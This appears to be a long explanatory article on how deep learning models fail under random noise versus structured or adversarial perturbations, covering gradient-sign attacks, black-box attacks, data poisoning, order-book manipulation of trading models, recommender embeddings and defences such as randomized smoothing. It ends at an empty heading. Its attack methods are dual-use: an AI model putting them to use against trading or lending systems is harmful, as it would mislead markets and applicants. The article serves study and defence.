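# How Deep Learning Models Fail under Random and Structured Input Noise in Trading and Recommendation

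## Random noise, structured perturbations and high-stakes predictions

Input noise is any difference between the data a machine learning model receives and the data it should have received. Examples include a price feed that drops a digit and a shopping history that includes presents for other people. Deep learning models often tolerate large random errors, but they can fail under much smaller changes that follow a pattern, especially one computed from the model itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early demonstrations of such failures, on spam filters, to 2004. It dates an effective general method for causing them, which two groups found independently, to 2013.

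A model's robustness is how little its output or performance changes under noise of a stated kind and size. A claim of robustness has to specify both, because a model can be robust to one kind of noise and fragile under another of the same size.

### What a model computes, and what its gradient gives an attacker

A trained model is a function *f* that takes a list of numbers *x* and returns a prediction *f(x)*. During training, the developer chooses a loss *L*, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the right answer *y*, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the average loss on the training data is small. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, and the model computes each prediction by arithmetic on *x*.

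Loan grading is one example. In *Robust Classification of Financial Risk*, Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the grade, from A to G, that the online lender LendingClub gives each applicant. The network used 50 facts about the applicant, such as a credit score, the ratio of the loan to income, and the US state. It matched the lender's grade for 94.46% of the test applications.

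The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope *g* is the rate at which the loss rises when that number rises and the others stay still. For a small change δ,

*L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d*.

Suppose there are three inputs with slopes 3, −2 and 0.1, and an attacker may move each by at most 0.01. Raising all three adds 0.03 − 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.011 to the loss. Raising the first and third and lowering the second adds 0.051. The best move is to follow the sign of each slope, and this is the whole of the fast gradient sign method:

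*x\* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)*,

where ∇ₓL is the gradient and ε the permitted change per input. The approximation holds only close to *x*, so stronger methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

On the loan network, computed changes averaging 1.3% per feature put 95% of applications in the wrong grade. The network was only a stand-in for LendingClub's own system, which is secret. Sarkar and colleagues also did not test random changes of the same size, so their result shows that the network is fragile but doesn't separate the effect of the changes' pattern from that of their size.

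### Measuring the size of a change

Whether a perturbation is small depends on how its size is measured. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, gives the two most common measures. L2, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input numbers. L-infinity is the largest single change. A third measure, L0, counts how many numbers changed.

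Measures of a perturbation's size can disagree badly. In an input of 100 prices, adding 0.1 to every price gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. Adding 1 to a single price gives the same length, but the largest change is ten times as big and 1 price changes instead of 100. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise choosing the measure to suit the task. For yes-or-no inputs, for instance, counting the changes makes more sense than measuring the largest one. Units also matter, because a change of 1 is trivial in annual income but enormous in a loan-to-income ratio, so Sarkar and colleagues put every feature on a common scale before changing it.

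The size of a perturbation to market data is naturally measured in money, but there is more than one way to do this. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who places orders on a stock exchange to change the data that other traders' models receive. They measured the attacker's cost (the change in the total value of the attacker's cash and shares), the capital required (the total dollar value of the orders if all were executed), and the attacker's shares as a percentage of those already on offer. The average cost was under a dollar, because few orders execute within a minute and prices fall about as often as they rise. Since a limit on cost would therefore have been useless, they limited capital instead.

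Recommenders learn from logs of behaviour, so researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation by the number of records it changes, whether clicks, purchases, ratings or whole user accounts.

### Random noise and structured perturbations

Random noise is drawn without regard to the model or the content of the data. For example, when prices have independent Gaussian errors, each error comes from the same bell curve, regardless of the price or the previous error. A structured perturbation is a change whose parts depend on one another, on the data or on the model.

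A frozen sensor is a less obvious example of a structured perturbation, since nobody intends it. The sensor keeps repeating its last valid reading, so each error equals that old reading minus the true current value, and the errors depend on the data and on each other. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests stuck sensors separately from Gaussian noise and points out that a stuck channel can still look plausible. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that changing the variance of independent noise cannot turn it into a frozen reading.

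The effect of missing data depends on what causes the gaps. A network that loses one reading in twenty by chance produces random noise. But according to Zhao and colleagues, monitoring of an electricity grid in an emergency loses whole runs of samples around the critical transition, when a forecast matters most. Company accounts also have non-random gaps. *Missing Financial Data* (Bryzgalova, Lerner and colleagues, 2022) examined 45 characteristics of 22,630 US-listed stocks from 1967 to 2020 and found that gaps cluster in time and across firms. Small companies have more of them, and extreme values are often more likely to be missing. An analyst who drops incomplete rows therefore trains a model on a sample with too few small and unusual companies.

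A forged headline is structured, because its words have to fit together to pass as news. Mistaken clicks can be random or structured. An accidental tap on an arbitrary item is close to random noise. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists accidental interactions alongside clickbait and position bias, the tendency to click whatever is at the top. Clickbait and position bias produce structured errors, because they lead many users to click the same items by mistake.

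Definitions of "structured" vary in the literature. Zhao and colleagues reserve the term for faults with a pattern over time or links between variables, so they classify adversarial attacks as "unstructured". Under the definition above, an attack computed from a model's gradient is structured, because each part of it depends on the model.

### Whether anyone chose it, and when it enters

Whatever the answer to the first question, two more apply: whether someone chose the perturbation to change the output, and whether it enters the training data or the data used for prediction.

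| Example | Pattern | Chosen to mislead? | Usual point of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian errors in prices | random | no | training or prediction |
| Frozen sensor | structured | no | prediction, and training if nobody cleans the archive |
| Data missing only in crises | structured | no | training or prediction |
| Forged headline | structured | yes | prediction |
| Mistaken click | random or structured | no | training |

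The worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation is the most harmful one within a size limit. It is worth computing even when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but a deliberate search might find it. If a determined search finds nothing, accidental perturbations of the same size are probably safe too.

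How easily an attacker can find a perturbation that works depends on their access to the system. With white-box access, the attacker knows the whole system, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient directly. With black-box access, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for everything in between. Limiting attackers to black-box access gives less protection than it might seem to, because they can estimate the gradient by changing inputs slightly and recording the effects, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and reuse it. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In the loan experiment, Sarkar and colleagues also tried an attack that used no gradient. They altered each feature in turn, found that the loan-to-income ratio changed the most grades, and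 then altered only that ratio, which an applicant could do by rounding a figure.

The appropriate defence depends on whether the data is changed before training or at prediction. Deliberately changing the training data, known as poisoning, corrupts the model's parameters and can affect its predictions even on clean inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that a defence against one threat need not cover the other. Training on worst-case inputs may make a classifier more stable around each input without detecting corrupted training records, and removing outliers from the training set does not guarantee stability under small input changes at prediction.

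### Trading systems and recommenders

An automated trading system has at least a price predictor and a trading rule that converts its predictions into orders. Goldblum and colleagues describe simple rules that act when a quantity crosses a threshold. Suppose the rule is to buy whenever the predicted rise exceeds 0.10%. An error that lowers the prediction from 0.11% to 0.09% cancels the purchase, while a much larger error that lowers it from 0.50% to 0.20% does not. Forecast error and lost money therefore need to be measured separately.

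Developers usually check a trading system with a backtest, which runs it on historical market data to see what it would have done. A backtest covers only conditions that occurred, so a model can pass and still respond in extreme ways to inputs slightly different from those in the record. Goldblum and colleagues propose using adversarial perturbations to look for these responses.

Recommenders mostly learn what people like from implicit feedback, such as clicks and purchases. Many represent each user and each item by an embedding, a short list of numbers that training adjusts. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) describes a matrix factorisation model that predicts a user's preference for an item by taking the dot product of the two embeddings, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The system then ranks the items the user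 has not yet interacted with by this score and shows the top *k*.

Take a user with embedding (1, 1) and three items:

- A, at (0.60, 0.50), scores 1.10.
- B, at (0.50, 0.55), scores 1.05.
- C, at (0.20, 0.40), scores 0.60.

Suppose the list is A, B, C and the user later chooses A and C, so those two are the relevant items. A common score is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit for relevant items ranked higher. When each item is either relevant or not, a relevant item at rank *r* adds 1/log₂(*r* + 1) to the total, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. NDCG divides this total by the highest total any order could give, so the score here is (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.63) = 0.92.

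Lowering the first number of A's embedding from 0.60 to 0.54 drops A's score to 1.04, which moves B to the top and reduces NDCG to (0.63 + 0.5)/1.63 = 0.69. Adding 0.2 to both of C's numbers is a change almost five times as large in Euclidean distance, yet C still scores only 1.00 and the order stays the same. A ranking has thresholds, just as a trading rule does. NDCG also doesn't reflect every change in the list the user sees, because it stays the same when two irrelevant items swap places.

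### What makes a prediction high-stakes

A prediction is high-stakes when an error causes a large loss, when the loss is hard to reverse, or when the loss happens before a person can intervene. High-frequency trading meets the last condition almost by definition, because the system decides and trades faster than a person can react. Loan grading is slower, but errors can be costly. Sarkar and colleagues report that moving to the next grade can change the interest rate by 2 to 5 percentage points, or $200 to $500 a year on a $10,000 balance. A system that recommends medical treatments could cause irreversible harm, and Wang and colleagues note that recommenders are already used in healthcare and education.

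Most of the evidence on recommenders comes from records of films people watched, goods they bought, songs they played and places they visited. *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) lists MovieLens, Amazon, LastFM, Netflix and Yelp among the datasets used most often in robustness research. Experiments on such data can show that a ranking is unstable, but not how much harm the same instability would do in a clinic, where the records are different and a doctor may check the list.

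### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The basic tool for comparing random and structured noise is a paired test. The experimenter gives the same trained model each input twice, once clean and once perturbed, and scores both predictions against the same correct answer. Windmann et al. and Zhao et al. both do this for forecasts. They corrupt the history the model receives but not the future values it has to predict, so any extra error comes from the corruption.

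To measure the effect of noise in training data, researchers have to compare two models on the same clean test set, one trained on clean records and the other on altered records. Zhang and colleagues express the result as a relative change, |*M′* − *M*|/*M*, where *M* is the score of the clean-trained model and *M′* is the score of the other. For example, a fall in NDCG from 0.40 to 0.36 is a 10% change. Two training runs can differ by chance even on identical data, so careful researchers repeat them or fix the random starting values.

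Clean performance belongs in the report as well. A loan model that gives everybody a C is perfectly robust and of no use.

The size of the noise must also match, on a stated ruler. For a limit ε, the two quantities to compare are

- average loss under random noise: the mean of *L(f(x + δ), y)* over inputs and over random δ of size ε;
- worst-case loss: the mean over inputs of the maximum of *L(f(x + δ), y)* over all δ of size at most ε.

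A few hundred random samples are usually enough to estimate the average harm well. Carlini and colleagues explain that the maximum usually can't be found, so a successful attack shows only that the worst case is at least that bad, and an attack may fail because it was poorly designed. As a check, they recommend also trying at least 10,000 random perturbations of the same size on each input. The most harmful result of the 10,000 belongs with the worst-case results rather than the random average, because it was selected based on the model's response.

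Accidental faults are harder to match in size with random noise. Windmann and colleagues give every fault a severity from 0 to 1. At severity 1, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a stuck sensor repeats the same reading for the entire input window. The resulting errors can differ considerably in Euclidean length. To isolate the effect of the pattern, an experimenter would have to measure the error from the stuck sensor and then draw random noise of the same length.

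## Image classifiers: why chosen perturbations can be far smaller than random noise

An image classifier takes a list of pixel brightnesses and returns the class with the highest score. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel, and the photographs that larger networks classify have about 150,000. This count, the dimension *d* of the input, largely determines how much larger a random perturbation must be than a chosen one to change the predicted class.

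### The gap for a linear score

Suppose a classifier computes a score *w·x*, the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and answers "cat" when the score is above a threshold and "dog" otherwise. A perturbation δ changes the score by *w·δ*, which equals ‖*w*‖‖δ‖ times the cosine of the angle between *w* and δ, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. For an image classified as "cat", the most harmful perturbation of length *e* points in the direction opposite to *w*, so the cosine is −1 and the score falls by *e*‖*w*‖.

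The direction of a random perturbation is independent of *w*. If we rotate the coordinate axes so that *w* lies along the first one, the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and *w* is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/*d* and the cosine is typically about 1/√*d* in size. A random perturbation of length *e* therefore moves the score by only about *e*‖*w*‖/√*d*.

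Suppose a classifier has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, so that ‖*w*‖ = 1, and it scores an image 0.5 above the threshold. An attacker who moves every input by 0.005 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.5, which brings it to the threshold. If each input moves by 0.005 in a random direction instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by 0.005. Random moves would have to be 100 times as large to typically change the score by 0.5.

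The factor of about √*d* varies widely between directions. If we follow a random line through the image in whichever direction reaches the boundary, the median distance is about 1.5√*d* times the shortest one. For one line in ten, the distance is 8√*d* times the shortest or more, because the line runs almost parallel to the boundary.

### Curved boundaries and partly random noise

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this result to nonlinear classifiers and to noise that is only partly random. Their "semi-random" perturbation starts with *m* random directions, and an attacker then builds the most harmful combination of them. With *m* = 1 the direction is entirely random. With *m* = *d* the attacker can build any perturbation at all. If *r* is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, the smallest one available from *m*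 random directions has a length of about

√(*d*/*m*) × *r*.

For a linear score, this is because the attacker can use only the part of *w* that lies within those *m* directions. That part typically has *m*/*d* of the squared length of *w*, so its length is √(*m*/*d*) × ‖*w*‖, and the perturbation has to be √(*d*/*m*) times as long.

When *m* is 1% of *d*, the factor is √100 = 10, whatever the dimension. For an image of 150,528 numbers, a purely random perturbation has to be about 388 times as long as the worst-case one, but an attacker given 1% of the possible directions needs one only 10 times as long. A little control therefore brings an attacker much closer to the worst case than to the random one. In the example with 10,000 inputs, someone who could alter only 100 of them would need a perturbation of length 5, ten times the minimum of 0.5.

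A deep network's boundary between two classes, the set of inputs on which their scores tie, can bend. To measure the bending, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary at a given point without crossing it, and keep the smaller of the two. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest such ball anywhere on the boundary, so a flat boundary has κ = 0. Their result requires κ*r* to be at most about 0.2 × *m*/*d*, with a correction that shrinks as *m* grows. This form makes sense because the perturbation must have length √(*d*/*m*) × *r* to reach the boundary. Over that distance the boundary bends away by about κ*r*²*d*/(2*m*), which is small compared with *r* only if κ*r* is small compared with 2*m*/*d*. The condition is therefore strictest for purely random noise, which must be largest to reach the boundary.

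Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula by measuring both lengths on 1,000 images for each of four combinations of network and dataset. They used LeNet, a small early network, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32-by-32 colour images in ten classes), and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet photographs. With *m* at 1/4, 1/16, 1/36, 1/64 and 1/100 of *d*, the average measured ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. The spread between images was small for the VGG networks (standard deviation at most 0.08) and larger for LeNet on digits (up to 0.34).

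The smallest *m* in these averages is *d*/100, still far above the *m* = 1 of a single random direction. The curvature condition also has weaker support than the formula, because Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices of the boundaries instead of measuring κ, which is hard in high dimensions. The slices looked nearly flat except where three classes met, and flat enough to satisfy the condition when *m* is about *d*/1,000.

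In another demonstration, they let the attacker combine only copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions, which gave about one direction for every 228 dimensions. The combination that changed the network's answer was too faint to see. These directions were not random, but √(*d*/*m*) still gave a fair estimate of how much larger the restriction would make the smallest successful perturbation.

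### What an error rate under noise implies

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from the other end. They asked how close the nearest error must be, given how often a classifier fails under random noise. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance *D* from an image, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every input. The noise then also has standard deviation σ along the line that leads straight to the boundary, so it crosses with probability Φ(−*D*/σ), where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*. If the classifier fails on a share μ of the noisy copies, solving for *D* gives

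*D* = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

An error rate of 1% gives Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is at distance 0.23. This distance doesn't depend on the dimension *d*, but the length of the noise does, and is typically σ√*d*. That is 0.17 in three dimensions, which is less than the distance to the nearest error, but 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, which is about 24 times that distance. A classifier that gets 99% of very noisy images right can therefore have an error much closer to the original image than those noisy images are.

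Lowering the error rate helps little. At the same σ, a classifier that misclassified only one in a billion noisy copies would still have an error at distance 0.60, about a ninth of the length of the noise.

The formula also suggests why models seem to tolerate random noise up to a point. If the boundary is flat and at distance *D*, the model misclassifies 0.003% of noisy copies when σ is *D*/4, 2.3% when it is *D*/2 and 16% when it is *D*. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) found a similar pattern in small networks trained on five datasets, including MNIST and two sets of medical records. As the noise increased, the error grew slowly, then fast, then levelled off once the predictions carried almost no information.

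Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the σ that produced a 1% error rate. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, a many-step gradient attack that pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the size limit. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the formula gives for a flat boundary, so a network's errors under random noise roughly predicted how close its adversarial errors would be.

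The predicted distance can still be far from the actual one for a single image. The model classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph as "miniature poodle". That rate implies a poodle error at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When the attack could target any class, it found an error at 0.024.

Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which requires no assumption about the boundary. If a classifier fails on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, no shape of error region can make this median distance larger than a flat boundary does. The theorem only covers distances from the noisy copies, so the evidence for clean images comes from the experiments.

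Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. Their paper, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reports that attacks become easier as resolution rises, which a larger gap between random and chosen noise doesn't by itself imply. They measured perturbations by the average squared change per input number. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the change needed to fool a classifier built on CLIP (a network trained on images and their captions) on 90% of the images fell tenfold, from 1.74 to 0.173 millionths.

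However, the high-resolution images contain 39 times as many numbers, so the perturbation's Euclidean length doubled, from about 0.15 to 0.29. Noise of a fixed strength per pixel would have become six times as long over the same increase in resolution. An attack on a larger image is therefore harder to see, but not shorter.

### Training on noisy images and on worst-case images

If errors under noise and adversarial errors are so closely linked, reducing one should reduce the other. Each has a standard training method. Noise augmentation adds fresh random noise to every training image and minimises the average loss on the noisy copies. Adversarial training takes the highest loss that any perturbation within the size limit ε can cause for each image, and minimises the average of these worst-case losses.

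That highest loss usually can't be computed exactly, so training approximates it with an attack. Before each update, the attack searches for a harmful δ against the current parameters, and training then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on *x* + δ. A ten-step attack adds ten gradient computations to every update. Later sections describe versions for trading models and recommenders.

In experiments by Ford and colleagues, noise augmentation and adversarial training each improved both kinds of robustness on average. Noise augmentation raised the level of random noise a network could take before failing 1% of the time by more, while adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error by more. Adversarial training also moved the network furthest from the flat-boundary line, in the safer direction.

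Both methods had drawbacks that would not show up in a test on these two kinds of noise. Ford and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on a benchmark of common image corruptions, each at five levels of severity. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Shot noise is random speckle like that seen in low light.

| Training | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Low contrast | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
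| Ordinary | 59.3 | 51.1 | 90.4 | 92.2 | 76.3 |
| Noise augmentation (σ = 0.1) | 91.8 | 79.6 | 71.5 | 58.9 | 81.2 |
| Adversarial training | 82.8 | 80.2 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 80.9 |

Overall accuracy rose by about five points, but accuracy in fog and at low contrast fell sharply. At the lowest contrast tested, the ordinary network scored 86%, the adversarially trained one 55% and the noise-augmented one 19%. This may be because a low-contrast image consists entirely of small differences in brightness, and both methods teach a network to disregard small differences, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

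Training on noisy images also did not eliminate the errors that noise causes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network on clean test images. On ImageNet, training with noise of σ = 0.4 reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 75.9% to 74.2%.

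The link between the two kinds of robustness helped expose bad defences. Several published defences had appeared to work because they left the attacker without a usable gradient, not because they moved the errors further from the inputs. None of those that Ford and colleagues tested improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have given reason to doubt them.

### One cause or two

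Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial errors and errors under random noise are two forms of the same phenomenon, but one of their results doesn't fit. Adversarial training made an MNIST network robust to small worst-case changes, yet under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes to every pixel but not large changes to some of them. A network whose behaviour is far enough from linear can therefore gain one kind of robustness while losing the other.

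In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) compared adversarial errors with ordinary mistakes on clean images. Labels for natural photographs can be ambiguous, so the researchers generated 60-by-60 images of curves and had a network classify whether each curve crossed itself. A program could compute the right answer for any curve. It could also estimate how far the curve was from having the opposite answer, a measure of difficulty that didn't depend on the network.

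After training on 66 million images, the network classified 98.75% of test images correctly. Its mistakes were mostly on hard cases. For 53% of the misclassified curves, a change no larger than the smallest distance tested would have made a different answer correct, compared with 6% of all curves. A pixel perturbation of length 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.86%. The new errors were not concentrated in hard cases, and many were on curves with an obvious crossing.

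Kindermans and Staats argue that the difference arises because an attack on the pixels almost always produces an image that no curve could generate, and which therefore lies outside the training data. When they let the attack change only the numbers that define the curve, so that every image still showed a real curve, accuracy fell no lower than 94.8%. They then trained a network with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.08 on the pixels, so that the training data included slightly altered images. Accuracy under the original pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly on hard cases.

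This doesn't directly contradict Ford and colleagues, because the "test error" in their title is error on noisy images, and the network had never trained on any. The success of noise training supports their claim. The experiment does rule out a looser version of it, that a classifier that rarely errs on clean images should have few adversarial errors, since clean accuracy of nearly 99% gave almost no protection.

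The noise defence worked far better here than on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Kindermans and Staats had more training images than ImageNet offers, and no wrong labels. The defence weakened at higher resolution. At 120 by 120 pixels, an attack with the same strength per pixel cut the noise-trained network's accuracy to 88.52%. The space around the training images grows so fast with dimension that noisy copies cover a shrinking share of it.

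More recent explanations are based on how much of the input space a network assigns to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from images of random noise and adjusted the pixels until a CIFAR-10 network was over 90% confident that each image showed, for instance, a cat. The resulting images varied substantially in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class (or about 20 by a different measure). If the images a network classifies as cats extend in nearly every direction, then a photograph of a dog is never far from an image that the network would classify as a cat.

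Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions were more robust to attack, but even the most robust had regions far larger than those of real images. However, the measured dimension and the vulnerability may both reflect how close the class regions lie to other inputs. Each sample starts as random noise and moves only as far as it must to reach the region, so a region close to every starting point will be measured as high-dimensional.

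Older theoretical work argued that high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier. The proofs assume that each class of images is spread fairly evenly through the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volumes that real classes occupy and found that they shrink at least exponentially as resolution rises. With these estimates, one of the main lower bounds on the probability of an adversarial example becomes negative and therefore uninformative. No known property of the geometry of real images makes robust classifiers impossible, and why trained networks are so far from robust remains an open question.

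### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used a network's tolerance of large random noise to prove that small chosen perturbations can't change its answer. The method makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. Others had proposed it earlier with weaker guarantees.

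Let *p*A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. The vote then stays the same under every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote shares can't change much, however erratic the network is at individual points. With two classes, the winning class loses the most votes when the network's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. Its share then falls from *p*A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*A). This limit equals *R*, since *p*B = 1 − *p*A.

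Ford and colleagues use the same formula. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, it gives a distance of 0.23 in both cases. For a single prediction from a linear classifier, an error exists at that distance, whereas no perturbation within that distance can change the outcome of the vote, whatever the network.

For an example with more classes, take σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.90 and *p*B = 0.05. Then Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) = −1.64, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.93 = 0.73. On an image of 150,528 numbers, the noise in each copy has a length of about 194. The network has to classify images correctly under noise hundreds of times as long as the perturbations the guarantee covers.

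Ordinary networks can't do this, so the method depends on noise augmentation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a comparison on CIFAR-10 that uses a different noise distribution and limits the sum of the absolute changes to 0.5. One earlier method gave correct and guaranteed answers for 12.8% of test images without noise augmentation and 60.4% with it.

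Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that no perturbation within the stated radius changes the label.

| Radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy without attack | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |

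A radius of 1.0 allows one pixel value to change from black to white, or 1,000 values to change by 8 steps out of 255 each. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger perturbations but destroys detail that the network needs, so accuracy on unattacked images fell from 67% to 44%.

Calculating the radius is also slow, because nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a deep network. Cohen and colleagues instead classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and used a cautious lower estimate of *p*A. This left at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was too large. The number of copies also limits the radius to just under 4σ, even if every copy gets the same answer.

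A prediction without a guarantee needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by altering an image so that the vote is nearly tied, which makes the system decline rather than give a wrong answer. Declining may be enough to harm a system that has to act within a fixed time.

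Later work has made randomized smoothing faster and applied it to more kinds of models. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* speeds up certification almost tenfold by calculating most of the noise's effect from a linear approximation of the network around the image. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models that take both images and text. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), the main practical weakness is still that the base network handles Gaussian noise poorly.

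The guarantee covers only one prediction, and only perturbations below one radius under one measure of size. An attacker doesn't have to stay within these limits. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defences, argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

### Structured noise inside a network

Smoothing and noise augmentation use unstructured noise, which gives every pixel an independent error of the same typical size. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether structured noise protects a network better. They used a small network that classifies pictures of clothing and added the noise to the network's intermediate values rather than to the image.

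To find the pattern, they passed clean and altered versions of the same images through the network and recorded how the values at an intermediate layer changed and which ones tended to change together. They then retrained the later layers on clean images while adding Gaussian noise with the same correlations at that layer. For comparison, they trained other networks with independent noise of the same total variance, so any difference in the results comes from the pattern of the noise.

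Under AutoPGD, a strong gradient-based attack, with changes limited to 0.16 per pixel, accuracy was 33% with patterned noise, 4% with independent noise of equal size at every intermediate number in the network, and 0% with no noise. On images with motion blur, accuracy was 64% with patterned noise, 29% with independent noise, and 30% with no noise. The later layers learn to ignore the directions in which an alteration moves the intermediate numbers when the noise varies most along those directions. Most of the variance of independent noise lies in other directions.

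The advantage was smaller (75% versus 59%) against Square, an attack that uses no gradients. Part of the gain against AutoPGD may therefore come from making the gradient harder to follow, which has misled researchers about defences before.

A noise pattern learned from one gradient-based attack protected about as well against the others. Patterns learned from natural corruptions mostly did not carry over. For example, noise modelled on motion blur gave little or no help against rotation. Stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training was still the better defence against attacks. Under a gradient attack limited to 0.1 per pixel, it gave 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for patterned noise.

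## Stock price predictors fed with random and chosen orders

A stock exchange publishes the orders waiting to trade, so a new order soon reaches every trading model that reads the feed. Goldblum and colleagues simulated this by adding random and chosen orders to historical records, then compared how much each kind reduced the accuracy of the same price predictors.

### From waiting orders to a prediction

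A limit order is an offer to buy at or below a stated price, or to sell at or above one. If nobody will trade at that price yet, the order waits in the exchange's order book, which lists how many shares are waiting at each price (the size). When the highest price a buyer will pay reaches the lowest price a seller will accept, the exchange matches the orders and removes them from the book.

The experiments used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019, with a snapshot every hundredth of a second during the first hour of trading. For each stock, the models trained on 16 days and faced a test on the next four. Goldblum and colleagues took the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices in each snapshot and reduced them to a single number, the size-weighted average:

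SWA = (sum of price × size) / (sum of sizes).

If buyers want 6,000 shares at $9.00 and sellers offer 4,000 at $9.01, the average is $9.004. Another 2,000 shares for sale at $9.01 raise it to $9.005. Extra sell orders therefore usually push the average up, although a trader would normally take them as a sign that the price is about to fall.

A model receives one minute of these averages, or 6,000 numbers, and predicts whether the average will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The thresholds put a third of the training cases in the "about the same" class. Goldblum and colleagues trained three models per stock: a linear classifier, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with four hidden layers of 8,000 units, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the series in order and carries a summary from step to step.

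### Adding orders to a recorded market

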